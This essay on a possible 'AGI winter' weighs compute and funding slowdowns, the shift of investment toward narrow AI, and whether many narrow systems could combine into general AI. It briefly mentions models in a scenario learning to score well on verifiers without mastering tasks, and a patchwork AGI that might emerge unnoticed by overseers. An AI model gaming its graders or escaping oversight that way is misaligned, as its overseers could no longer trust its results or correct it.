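Even without a crisis, spending cannot keep growing as it has. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, explained why in a debate quoted in *What happens if we have another AI winter*. The most expensive training run of 2020 cost perhaps $5 million, and over the next five years the cost rose about 300-fold. Another 300-fold rise would bring it to about $500 billion in 2030, and "there's just not enough money in the world" for that. Kokotajlo concluded that if AI has not radically changed the economy by the end of the decade, there will be "a bit of an AI winter", or at least a gradual slowdown.

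Total spending supports the same conclusion. If the four big firms' capital expenditure kept growing by 84% a year, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030. One leading technology chief executive has said spending could reach $4 trillion that year, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

Some slowing may already be under way. OpenAI's computing capacity tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI expects it to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the low tens of gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts would mean growth of about 2.5 times a year. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues for a much sharper slowdown, in which training compute grows three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 than it does now, so that progress that took six years would take 20 to 25. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that present trends could last until 2030, but names investor sentiment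 and tight regulation among the most credible reasons they might not.

All of these are forecasts of slower growth from a very high level, but the scenario requires funding for general AI to fall sharply. Even if the four big firms' combined spending stayed flat at $700 billion a year, they would still be adding an enormous number of machines.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how much slower growth in compute would delay AI. They measure an AI agent's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

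Their model has two equations. Y is the time horizon, C the compute used for training, E the compute used for experiments, and A the efficiency of the algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute. In the second, experiments improve algorithms. The constant λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate is constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run A grows λ/β times as fast as E.

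Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If training and experiments also take constant shares of the total, F must be a power law. With γ as its exponent, the result is:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Everything before the last term is constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month would then take about five years, instead of about two and a half at the old pace.

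Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share their algorithms. The law fitted fairly well over a ten-thousand-fold range of training compute, though gains seemed to level off slightly at the top. They then applied it to OpenAI's 2025 forecasts of its own spending, in which growth stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. On this projection, an AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80% of the time would be delayed by seven years. The hardest milestones are delayed most because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the slight levelling-off is real, the delays lengthen considerably, from two years to seven for one-week tasks.

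Even these long delays assume that OpenAI's spending keeps rising. In a true collapse, compute might not grow at all. The formula would then be too pessimistic, because it describes steady growth and would give no progress. Under the second equation, researchers with a fixed stock of machines keep finding better algorithms, although each year's percentage gain is smaller than the last. General AI would therefore keep improving, but very slowly, and part of the improvement that the scenario attributes to one late discovery would happen gradually before it.

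Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model's main restriction is treating experimental compute as the only limit on research. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then reduces progress by 45% instead of 50%. But they also assume there will be no intelligence explosion driven by software alone, in which AI does the research and needs few extra chips. If AI is already speeding up research as much as METR estimates, that assumption may not hold for long.

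### How likely is a collapse?

Grunewald's 2023 article contains the most precise forecast, a 5% chance that yearly global investment in AI would fall by half or more by 2030. He was answering the investor William Eden, who had argued that AI systems were too unreliable, would not improve much more and would not make enough money. Grunewald thought earlier winters had come from a failure to produce impressive results, which AI was now producing. He also thought most investors were paying for useful tools, so a long wait for general AI need not drive them away.

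The estimate needs updating in both directions. Progress since 2023 has been at least as fast as Grunewald expected, but he also predicted that ChatGPT and similar products would be profitable within one or two years, and OpenAI is now losing tens of billions of dollars. Spending has also grown so much that a fall by half would be milder than it sounds. Half of what the four big firms plan to spend in 2026 is about $365 billion, well above the roughly $250 billion they spent in 2024. Grunewald admitted in the comments on *The prospect of an AI winter* that such a fall might not look like a winter, and that transformative AI could arrive within five years of it anyway. Because so much of the money is borrowed, the chance of a cut that size by 2030 now looks higher than 5%. A collapse caused by a technical stall looks less likely than it did in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks,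 thinks progress could hit a wall but probably won't.

The AI Futures Project expects rapid AI progress rather than a stall. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved. Kokotajlo, the most bullish, gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November, after METR's estimate, every forecast in the project's new update put the likely arrival of such an AI in 2027. The forecasts also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

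The new forecast uses several methods that roughly agree. Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement along a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending what staff at AI companies say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate of the acceleration, gives February 2027. But most of these methods draw on data from one company, so they are less independent than they look. In August, the group's most aggressive model gave a less than 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November. The model was therefore wrong about something, and the group has not determined what.

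Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam expects one even later.

The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, but the group does take limits on money seriously. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to hold progress back, not counting any help from AI. They now think that AI's help will come before the slowdown. If they are right, a funding collapse would have to happen within about a year to prevent it, and the data centres companies have already paid for would still be running.

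## Whether investors would turn to narrow AI

If investors abandoned general AI, they could move their money to narrow AI, as the scenario requires, or out of AI altogether. Some narrow AI companies raised billions of dollars in 2026. But most narrow products now depend on general models, so much of the money invested in them would still fund general AI.

### The appeal of a narrow product

The maker of a narrow system can usually describe what it does, measure its performance and name the customers who want it. A laboratory working towards AGI has to ask its backers to wait for something whose abilities and market nobody can specify in advance.

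Narrow systems can also be much cheaper to run. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that running a model with 7 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Belcak and colleagues also estimated that a small model could handle 40–70% of the requests that three open-source systems for building AI agents send to a large one.

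Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, has most of these attractions. Its software predicts how molecules fit together, which helps chemists choose what to make. In Isomorphic's own results, the software was about 76% accurate at predicting how antibodies grip their targets, against 48% for AlphaFold 3, an earlier system from the same group of companies (Buntz, 2026, *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*). The buyers are large drug companies. Eli Lilly paid $45 million upfront and could pay up to $1.7 billion more, depending on performance, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*.

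Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced on 17 November that it had raised $5 billion, on top of $2.1 billion in May. The November round closed while the stock market was falling, which suggests that nervous investors will still fund narrow AI. But Anthropic sold its first public shares at about the same time, so investors were still funding general AI too.

The other large case is Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, which provided 15 million rides in 2025. Waymo announced in February 2026 that it had raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion (*Accelerating our global growth*, 2026). In October it took out its first loan, of $5 billion. *'Complement our equity financing with debt'* (Dina, 2026) gives the interest rate as 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. The loan is expensive, but far cheaper than borrowing at the roughly 18% that buyers of CoreWeave's bonds demanded in November.

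Neither Isomorphic nor Waymo shows that narrow AI is a safe investment. Isomorphic's first clinical trials have slipped by a year, to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* (2026), and in November the company still described them as upcoming. Waymo began as a Google "moonshot" 17 years ago, according to Fortune (2026). It was still losing money, even before interest and depreciation, when it sought a loan, according to Octus. Alphabet also supplied $13 billion of the $16 billion Waymo raised in February, if Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) is right. Alphabet's willingness to wait for returns does not show that the wider market prefers narrow AI.

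These sums are also small compared with current spending on general AI. Waymo and Isomorphic together raised about $28 billion in 2026, some 4% of what the four largest technology companies plan to spend on equipment this year. If those companies halved that spending, narrow AI would need to take in about 13 times that $28 billion to absorb the difference. It is hard to see how it could spend that much, so most of the money would probably go back to shareholders or into other industries.

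Venture capital does not yet show a turn to narrow AI either. Nearly 65% of the world's venture capital in the first quarter of 2026 went to Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Waymo, according to figures from the data firm Crunchbase quoted in TechTarget's *Is the AI bubble about to burst, or is it recalibrating?*. Waymo is the only narrow AI company of the four.

### The "Bright Winter" scenario

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, contains the fullest recent description of a world that settles for narrower AI. It presents five scenarios to help governments plan, without predicting that any of them will happen. In one, "The Plateau", general AI hits technical limits. The happier of that scenario's two endings is called "A Bright Winter".

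The story starts in 2025. Models do well at coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but still make elementary mistakes about physics. Agents designed to do anything on a computer are slow, expensive and easily sidetracked. Agents designed for one job do better, and by the end of the year accountants use them every day to reconcile financial statements.

Developers then run short of good training data. They increasingly train models by trial and error, with a program called a verifier grading each attempt. This works well on tightly defined tasks, but each field needs its own verifier, and models often learn to score well without mastering the task. Training in one field therefore improves performance in others only a little. Funding also becomes scarce, partly because a trade war between the United States and China has made American data centres more expensive. Very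 large models still appear in 2026, since companies had paid for the data centres before the downturn.

By late 2026 the best models are barely improving, but small models are getting better thanks to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. People can now run capable models on phones and laptops, and volunteers adapt them to particular languages and communities.

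In early 2027 the fictional company FrontierAI, the leading developer, gambles on a training run with five times as much compute as any public model. The resulting model is only slightly more reliable than its predecessors. When FrontierAI's chief executive mentions a possible AI winter in an interview, AI shares plunge. Start-ups close or become consultancies, and only the biggest firms, with established customers and their own infrastructure, are secure. Ordinary users hardly suffer, as tens of millions of them keep their coding assistants and digital companions, and cheap open-source alternatives hold prices down. Investors cautiously return during 2028, this time backing companies that solve practical problems.

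This sequence includes the first two steps of the AGI winter scenario, the funding collapse and the turn to narrow AI, but not the later ones. The specialised systems become useful but not superhuman, and the biological models still cannot accurately simulate specific viral mutations. Many of the small models are compressed or adapted versions of general ones. The slump lasts little more than a year, which leaves less time for unused resources to build up. In the darker ending, "Decentralised Mayhem", FrontierAI's gamble succeeds, so the breakthrough comes from the biggest training run in the world rather than a small project. A rival catches up four months later.

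Under this timetable, AI progress should have flattened by now. Instead, it has sped up. A plateau could still come later, but general models would be far more capable by then, so companies would have even less reason to build narrow ones from scratch.

### Three destinations for the money

The main objection to the idea that investors would turn to narrow AI is that one general model can serve many industries. A hospital, a law firm and a software company can all use the same large language model, and their payments help fund the next general model. By contrast, XCON, an expert system from the 1980s, could only configure DEC's computers. The strength of this objection depends on what investors mean by a narrow product.

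Investors could fund small specialist models trained from scratch only on data from one field. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Funding these models does little to advance general AI.

Investors could instead fund general models tuned for one field. A developer takes a finished general model and trains it further on, for example, medical records. If the general model is free to download, its maker may earn nothing from this. But the tuned model gets most of its ability from the general one, so its owner will want a better general model to start from next time. If general AI stopped improving, tuned models would lose one of their main sources of progress.

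Investors could instead fund products built on existing general models. A start-up might sell contract reviews to law firms, send each contract to a general model and pay that model's developer for every use. Part of the money would then still go to general AI, even though the investment was nominally in narrow AI.

Only specialist models trained from scratch fit the AGI winter scenario, because they could keep improving for years while general AI did not. The other two kinds of narrow AI tend to improve and stall along with general AI.

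Even companies that seem to build only narrow AI can be hard to classify. Waymo trains and tests its driving software in a simulator that can create rare events, such as a car driving the wrong way down the road. Waymo (2026) built the latest version on Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Genie 3's developers call such models "a key stepping stone along the path to AGI" in the summary of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. Money for driverless taxis therefore gives Alphabet another reason to fund general research. Similarly, many of the small models that *Exstill* describes support a large one. Some screen its incoming messages, and others draft its next few words so that it can answer faster. They would be much less useful without the large model.

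### Specialists against generalists

Performance will partly decide which of the three attracts the money. An early test came in 2023, when the financial data company Bloomberg released BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model trained on both financial and general text. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT's published results with those of GPT-4, OpenAI's general model of the time, and of small models trained for a single task. The scores are out of 100.

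| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the mood of financial news and posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Answering linked questions about company accounts | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4, perhaps because it was larger, beat the finance model on every task except finding names. The small models beat both on two tasks, but they were very narrow. The one that found names used an older statistical method and had been trained on similar financial documents. A version trained on general text scored only 17.2.

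Since then, general models have learned from far more text. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) gives the example of ConfliBERT, a language model for research on political conflict. When its developers built it, the best general alternative had learned from about 3.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A recent successor to that general model learned from 2 trillion, about 600 times as many, including a great deal of text about wars that nobody had chosen for that purpose. As a result, training a model from scratch on one field's texts adds less and less.

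The argument has been fiercest in medicine. OpenEvidence, which answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, reached a valuation of $12 billion in early 2026. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperformed both OpenEvidence and a rival product, UpToDate Expert AI. The same group repeated the comparison with newer models, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2026. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the general models scored 90–97% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, against 88–90% for the clinical tools. The gap was wider on a test of agreement with expert clinicians, where the general models scored 77–88 and the clinical tools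 61–63. Twelve clinicians who did not know which system had written each answer also rated the general models higher on 100 real queries.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, which they deny. It also pointed out that general models may have seen the exam questions and answers in training. Spichak (2026) consulted two outside experts for *Generalist Versus Specialist*, and they found the 100 real queries the most convincing part of the study. Training on published exams would not have helped the models much with those queries.

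Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, then found the opposite. They asked 149 American physicians to compare pairs of answers without knowing their origin. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence to three general models on all five measures. On accuracy, its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points, but by only 14 points on questions from a public test. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the participants, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the survey.

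Vishwanath and colleagues took real questions from a hospital's ChatGPT service, and Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence, so each study favoured the kind of tool whose users had supplied the questions. Doctors may ask the two kinds of tool for different things. The studies also provide little evidence about specialist models trained from scratch, because OpenEvidence and UpToDate have not disclosed their underlying models.

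The evidence from laboratory science is also mixed. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions that require interpreting experimental evidence such as spectra and microscope images. The 24 general models averaged 37.3% and the four science models averaged 25.0%. But the science models all came from one series, and the comparison does not separate the effect of specialising from differences in the models' size and quality.

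Tuning a model for one field can make up for a large difference in size. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierMat*, wrote 330 problems based on current research in materials science. A small open model scored 36.7% on them. After further training on materials science, it scored 55.4%, about the same as GPT-6 Astra, the best general model they tested, which scored 53.7%. The small model's overall performance on general tests did not fall. The same team wrote the problems and used them to guide the tuning, which may have inflated the tuned model's score. In medicine, *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, a tuned version of Google's general Gemma model, outperformed much larger general models on medical images. Its smallest version cost 1/500 as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison.

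Very small models can also outperform large ones on routine work. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a model with 0.1 billion parameters sorted patients' requests better than two much larger language models. Only the small model had been trained on the hospital's own data, so the comparison was uneven, but a hospital choosing a system would face the same options.

On this evidence, specialized AI systems will still be useful, but most of the successful ones are tuned general models. Systems built from scratch look strongest where the data are very unlike ordinary language, as in drug design. Those fields may be important, but there would have to be many more of them for the scenario to happen. An investor has little reason to pay for building a system from scratch when the work is mainly reading, writing and reasoning.

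### Pressure for profits

Investors could also slow work on general AI while keeping their money in the companies that build it. In a long slump they would tolerate fewer losses. An AI that can do AI research earns little until it works, whereas companies will pay now for software that answers customers' calls. A laboratory under pressure would move staff and computers from research to products. Some of its researchers might welcome the change, as Nilsson thought his colleagues had when they turned to "weak AI" in earlier decades.

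There is already some evidence of this pressure. OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, in March 2026, six months after launching it as a separate app. TechTarget attributes the decision mainly to the cost of running it. But Sora had a fairly narrow use, and OpenAI kept paying for its general models. One closure proves little, but it suggests that a company short of money can cut its narrow products first.

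Product work and general research also overlap. Coding assistants are among the easiest AI products to sell, and AI laboratories use them to build their next models. A laboratory that dropped everything except coding would look narrower to its investors but would still be working on one of the abilities that matter most for an intelligence explosion.

The usual reply is that the richest firms could keep funding general AI from their own profits. One of them, Google, already makes a leading general model, Gemini 4 Argon, which had the highest score in the test by Han and colleagues. If OpenAI or Anthropic ran out of money, a larger company could buy it or hire its staff, and the research would continue.

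This reply is convincing for a credit squeeze but weaker for a technical stall. If larger models were no better than smaller ones, even a company with plenty of cash would hesitate to build them, and its shareholders would probably object. Research on general AI could then shrink a lot. But unless a law restricted AI to narrow tools, the company would have little reason to replace its general models with hundreds of specialized ones. Customers would already be paying for the general models, and the cheapest option would be to tune, compress and sell them in as many fields as possible.

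## Whether many narrow systems could add up to a general one

If investors funded hundreds of narrow systems that each came to beat the best humans in its field, the AGI winter scenario would still require those systems to stay separate for years and then combine quickly. People disagree about whether they would. Some expect such a collection to become general gradually, as its owners connect one skill to another. Others expect a jump once a program can coordinate the parts well. Sceptics think the collection would never become general, because having many skills does not give it the ability to learn new ones.

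The scenario works only if narrow systems combine into a general one suddenly. If they combined gradually, people would have years of warning, and if they could not be combined at all, the late discovery would have to supply general ability by itself.

### Joining skills when it pays

In 2014, an immediate reply to the AGI winter comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* took the gradual view. It suggested that having any two AIs might be much like having one AI with both their skills. If so, anyone who owned specialist AIs in five fields would already be close to owning the combined system that the comment warned about. The reply also suggested that people who have two systems will reliably combine them if the combination is useful. For example, a speech recogniser and a translation program make a telephone interpreter, and some company will sell one as soon as both parts work well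 enough. The gaps between the spikes on the radar chart would then fill while the spikes were still growing.

Another exchange in the thread concerns the self-driving car that would not build a boat to reach Japan. One participant answered that as people kept improving the car, it would come closer to doing so. Checking for a ferry and driving to it would be a small change, and a later version might find a dealer and buy a boat. If the dealer's business were also automated and communicated closely with the car, the two together would not be very different from a car that could make a boat.

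But in this story a programmer adds each step after noticing the need for it. An owner who wanted to reach the top of a roadless mountain would have to wait for another update. The A+B argument has the same limit, because companies build the combinations they expect to sell. A thousand specialists can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and nobody will design a product for each. Joining skills by hand therefore covers common needs but misses the unusual ones, where general intelligence would help most.

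The participant who raised the boat defined "strong AI", the thread's term for AGI, as something that can create weak AIs to solve problems. By that definition, whether a collection of narrow systems can create new skills matters more than how many it already has.

### Services that make new services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, described advanced AI as a growing set of services. A service is any task that a system performs for a person or another program, such as translating a page. Drexler equated general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he made this ability central to his account. By that definition, a set of services is general if it includes the service of developing new services, even when every service in the set is fairly narrow.

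Developing a service requires interpreting the request, suggesting designs, asking about unclear points, building and testing the product, watching it in use and improving it. Drexler saw no need for one system to do all of this. He pointed out that division of labour appears even inside single models. In one translation system, a managing component passed each fragment of a sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. During training, the networks came to specialise in different aspects of the text without being assigned them.

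Drexler also sketched how a collection could find the right member for a job. A trained network turns every task and every service into a vector, a list of numbers that gives its position in a space with many dimensions. Training places tasks near the services that perform them well. A common measure of nearness between a task vector t and a service vector s is the cosine of the angle between them:

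cos θ = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

A value near 1 means a close match, and a value near 0 means no relation. In a simplified example with three dimensions, for vision, medicine and language, a request to examine a chest X-ray might be (0.9, 0.4, 0). A scan-reading service at (0.8, 0.6, 0) scores 0.97, while a translation service at (0, 0.1, 1) scores 0.04. For searches on a larger scale, Drexler cited a method that finds the 100 nearest vectors among more than ten million within milliseconds.

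If no service closely matches a request, the collection has a gap. Drexler proposes a second layer of systems that train a new model on demand, which takes longer and costs more the first time. If those systems also fail, a third, even slower layer does AI research, trying out new model designs, training methods and data.

Most of the general ability would lie in developing new services for tasks that no existing service can do, which is harder than finding an existing one. In 2019, Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. METR's estimate of how much AI now speeds up research at Anthropic suggests that this dependence is shrinking, but the AI doing that research is a general model rather than a set of narrow services.

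Drexler thought AI could come to improve AI quickly without a technological discontinuity. His account also blurs the line between general and narrow AI, and the diversion link depends on that line. By his definition, a company that sold automated AI development during an AGI winter would be building general AI, even if its investors believed they had given up on it.

### From tools to agents

Drexler argued that bounded services, each of which does a task and stops, could deliver the value people hope to get from AGI. The essayist Gwern doubts that AI will stay so limited. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a tool AI gives an answer and leaves the action to a person, as a map program does when it proposes a route, while an agent AI acts by itself. Gwern thinks competition will push developers to turn tools into agents.

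Speed is one reason to remove people from the process. If a person takes up half the time of each trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the whole process. The better the software gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Human involvement also became a drawback in chess tournaments for teams of humans and programs. According to Gwern, from around 2007 victories came increasingly from human mistakes, some as trivial as a wrong mouse click.

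Agents can also learn more efficiently, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program must find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a component fails. It needs something like a hundred tests if it picks temperatures at random, but only seven if it uses each result to halve the remaining range. AlphaGo learned to play at a professional level by imitating human games, but became superhuman by playing against itself. Language models complicate this part of the argument, since they gained much of their breadth by predicting fixed collections of text.

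The forum post *Tools want to become agents* makes a shorter argument. When someone asks a tool AI for the best plan that their resources allow, the AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may well be to let it act.

An agent can still be narrow, like a trading program that acts without supervision but knows only about markets. But the person an agent replaces often carried results between tools, chose which tool to use next and noticed when an answer made no sense, so the owner has to automate that coordination too. This makes it more likely that narrow systems will be joined gradually, because each company has its own reason to connect its tools and does not have to wait for the others. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the change.

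### A patchwork that becomes general

The best-developed case for a possible jump is *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. It describes how general ability might appear in a network of AI agents, none of which has it alone, and calls the result patchwork AGI. In its example, four agents together produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A combines the results.

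They expect cost to encourage this division of labour. Most tasks do not justify the price of the most capable model, so people will buy cheaper, specialised systems. Shared technical standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make it easier for one agent to find and use skills built by others.

Tomašev and colleagues write that the change from a network of agents to a patchwork AGI could be gradual or "rapid and sudden". A new orchestrator, the program that splits up tasks and assigns them, could cause a sudden change if it were much better at choosing agents and tools, because the improvement would apply to every specialist in the network at once. Cheaper connections might have a similar effect. If linking two agents cost $10,000 in engineering, companies would make only the most valuable links. If a common standard cut the price to $10, a huge number of links would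 become worthwhile at once.

A laboratory can test a single model before releasing it, but a patchwork of narrow systems has no release date, so it might become general without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and watching for clusters of agents that keep working together. Agents might turn to people for physical work or rare expertise, which would fill some of the gaps without any new AI. Tomašev and colleagues present all this as a possibility worth preparing for and do not estimate how likely it is.

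Belova, Kansal and colleagues at Princeton University want to build something similar on purpose. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), they propose "societies" of small models, each superhuman in one domain, with a small general-purpose model to interpret each request and divide it among them. They warn that a loose ensemble would not reliably produce collective intelligence, because the models might duplicate work, make inconsistent assumptions and leave conflicts unresolved. Even a well-organised society would approach the breadth of AGI only "asymptotically", as people added specialists and improved the coordination, which is closer to the gradual view than to a jump.

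*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) makes the bolder claim that coordination is what today's models lack. It cites a test of causal reasoning on which leading models score at least 96% on a safety measure for questions about what tends to occur together, but only 20–75% for questions about what would have happened under different conditions. The paper predicts that larger models and more training will not narrow this gap to 10 points, while added machinery for checking, memory and oversight should close most of it. A larger model that narrowed the gap that far without such machinery would refute the prediction.

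A group can improve a great deal while its members stay the same. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raised the share of planted contradictions that a system found from 10.6% to 57.5% by going from one agent to eight with a shared memory. But all eight agents ran on the same general model, so the result is weak evidence about what combining narrow models would achieve.

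It is also unclear where the coordinator would come from. It would need enough competence in every field to divide up any request and detect bad answers. Belova and colleagues give this job to a general-purpose language model. The world of the 2014 comment has no general AI, and building such a coordinator would mean solving most of that problem. A narrow coordinator would be easier to build, but it would handle only the kinds of project that its designers had foreseen. In 2026 general models can already coordinate other systems, though imperfectly. If funding collapsed now, the specialists would still have such a coordinator, but it would improve more slowly.

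### What the parts have to share

Answering a question about diabetic kidney disease, one of Belova and colleagues' examples, may require coordinating specialists in diabetes, kidneys, the heart and drugs.

Narrow systems that work together need a shared representation, so that a term or number means the same thing in each. A laboratory might report creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, as 2 milligrams per decilitre. A drug program that uses micromoles per litre needs the figure 177, and would greatly overestimate the patient's kidney function if it received 2 instead. Belova and colleagues want specialist systems to share explicit structures such as knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts joined by stated relations, because free text is too easily misunderstood.

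Somebody or something must also split the task into parts and put them in the right order. The drug specialist needs the diagnosis and the kidney results before it can assess a dose, while the heart specialist can work at the same time as the others. The answer then needs checking against clinical guidelines and lists of dangerous drug combinations. Belova and colleagues advise against leaving that check to the model that wrote the answer.

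Long projects need a memory that outlasts any one agent and that agents can use without reading all of it. In Qi and colleagues' system, agents publish short results with references to the earlier work they used. A search returns a limited number of results, ranked by relevance and by how much later work builds on them. If an agent crashes, the group loses only that agent's unfinished work.

Engineers have at least partial solutions to all these problems. Sceptics doubt that the collection could meet the remaining requirement, which is to learn skills nobody built into it.

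### Skills that nobody built

Sceptics in the 2014 thread used chess as their example. People had once expected chess programs to lead to general AI, but the programs became superhuman and taught researchers little that they could use for general intelligence. One participant said the work had produced efficient ways to search large numbers of moves, but nothing comparable to "chunking", the human habit of seeing several pieces as one familiar pattern.

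The objection is strongest against a fixed collection of narrow systems. If a new virus appeared, a good coordinator could combine existing genetics, protein and chemistry programs to read the virus's genes, predict the shapes of its proteins and propose drugs, without any program needing a new skill. But to recognise the disease in a lung scan, some system must learn from scans that did not exist when engineers built the collection. If no system in the collection can gather those scans and train a model on them, people will have to do it.

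*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) recommends that AI researchers stop claiming generality. It argues that a system for predicting how proteins fold benefits from concentrating on proteins, even as its makers need to know less about them. The argument concerns what researchers should aim for, and it does not show that many specialized systems together would fall short of general ability.

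One reply to the sceptics is that human society handles new fields even though no person has mastered medicine, law and engineering, because universities train new kinds of specialist. The objection would not apply to a collection of AI systems that could also train new specialists, and Drexler's proposal includes this ability. The disagreement is therefore about whether a system can make good specialists in unfamiliar fields without already having general intelligence.

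Belova and colleagues describe some progress towards this in medicine. Their method turns paths through a medical knowledge graph into questions with worked reasoning, then trains a small model on them. One model learned from more than 24,000 such questions. Another, with 14 billion parameters, trained only on chains of one to three links but could then answer questions that needed four or five. On the hardest questions it outperformed the far larger GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The method automates much of the work of making a specialist model, but somebody must first have organised the field's knowledge into a graph, which nobody has done for a new disease.

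### Twenty hand-offs

A simple calculation shows how better coordination could produce a jump. Suppose a project needs 20 hand-offs, in which a coordinator passes one specialist's work to the next. The specialists never fail. Each hand-off succeeds independently with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the project, so the chance of success is *p*^20. The last column shows how many hand-offs a project could have before its chance of success fell to one half.

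| Success of each hand-off | Success of the 20-step project | Hand-offs at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | about 14 |
| 99% | 82% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 693 |

Raising the success rate of each hand-off from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of the failures and more than doubles the project's chance of success, even though no specialist has improved. The effect is larger in longer projects. With 200 hand-offs, the chance of success is practically zero at 95%, 13% at 99% and 82% at 99.9%. Long projects would fail for years and then quickly start to succeed, a change that someone measuring single hand-offs would have seen coming.

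The whole system improves only as fast as the coordinator does. If engineers halved the coordinator's per-step failure rate every year, starting from 5%, the 20-step project would succeed 36% of the time at first, then 60%, 78% and 88% in the next three years. That improvement is quick, but too gradual to call an explosion. A sudden takeoff would require one discovery that raised the coordinator's per-step success rate most of the way to 99.9% within months. This calculation shows why such a discovery would matter so much, but gives no reason to expect one.

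The example also leaves out the specialists' own failures. If each of 20 specialists did its part correctly 98% of the time, the project would succeed no more than 67% of the time, even with a perfect coordinator. The number of hand-offs is not fixed either, since a larger group usually needs more communication. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance rises and then declines as a group grows. Hand-offs also differ in difficulty. An agent has to compress what it knows into a message and may leave out something the receiver needs.

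However, the example assumes that failures are never repaired. Suppose the coordinator still succeeds at 95% of hand-offs on the first try, but a checker catches four out of five failures and the coordinator gets one more try at those. Each hand-off then succeeds 98.8% of the time, and the whole project succeeds 79% of the time instead of 36%. Checking also helps in practice. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that errors multiplied 17.2-fold in groups without checking and 4.4-fold under a central coordinator.

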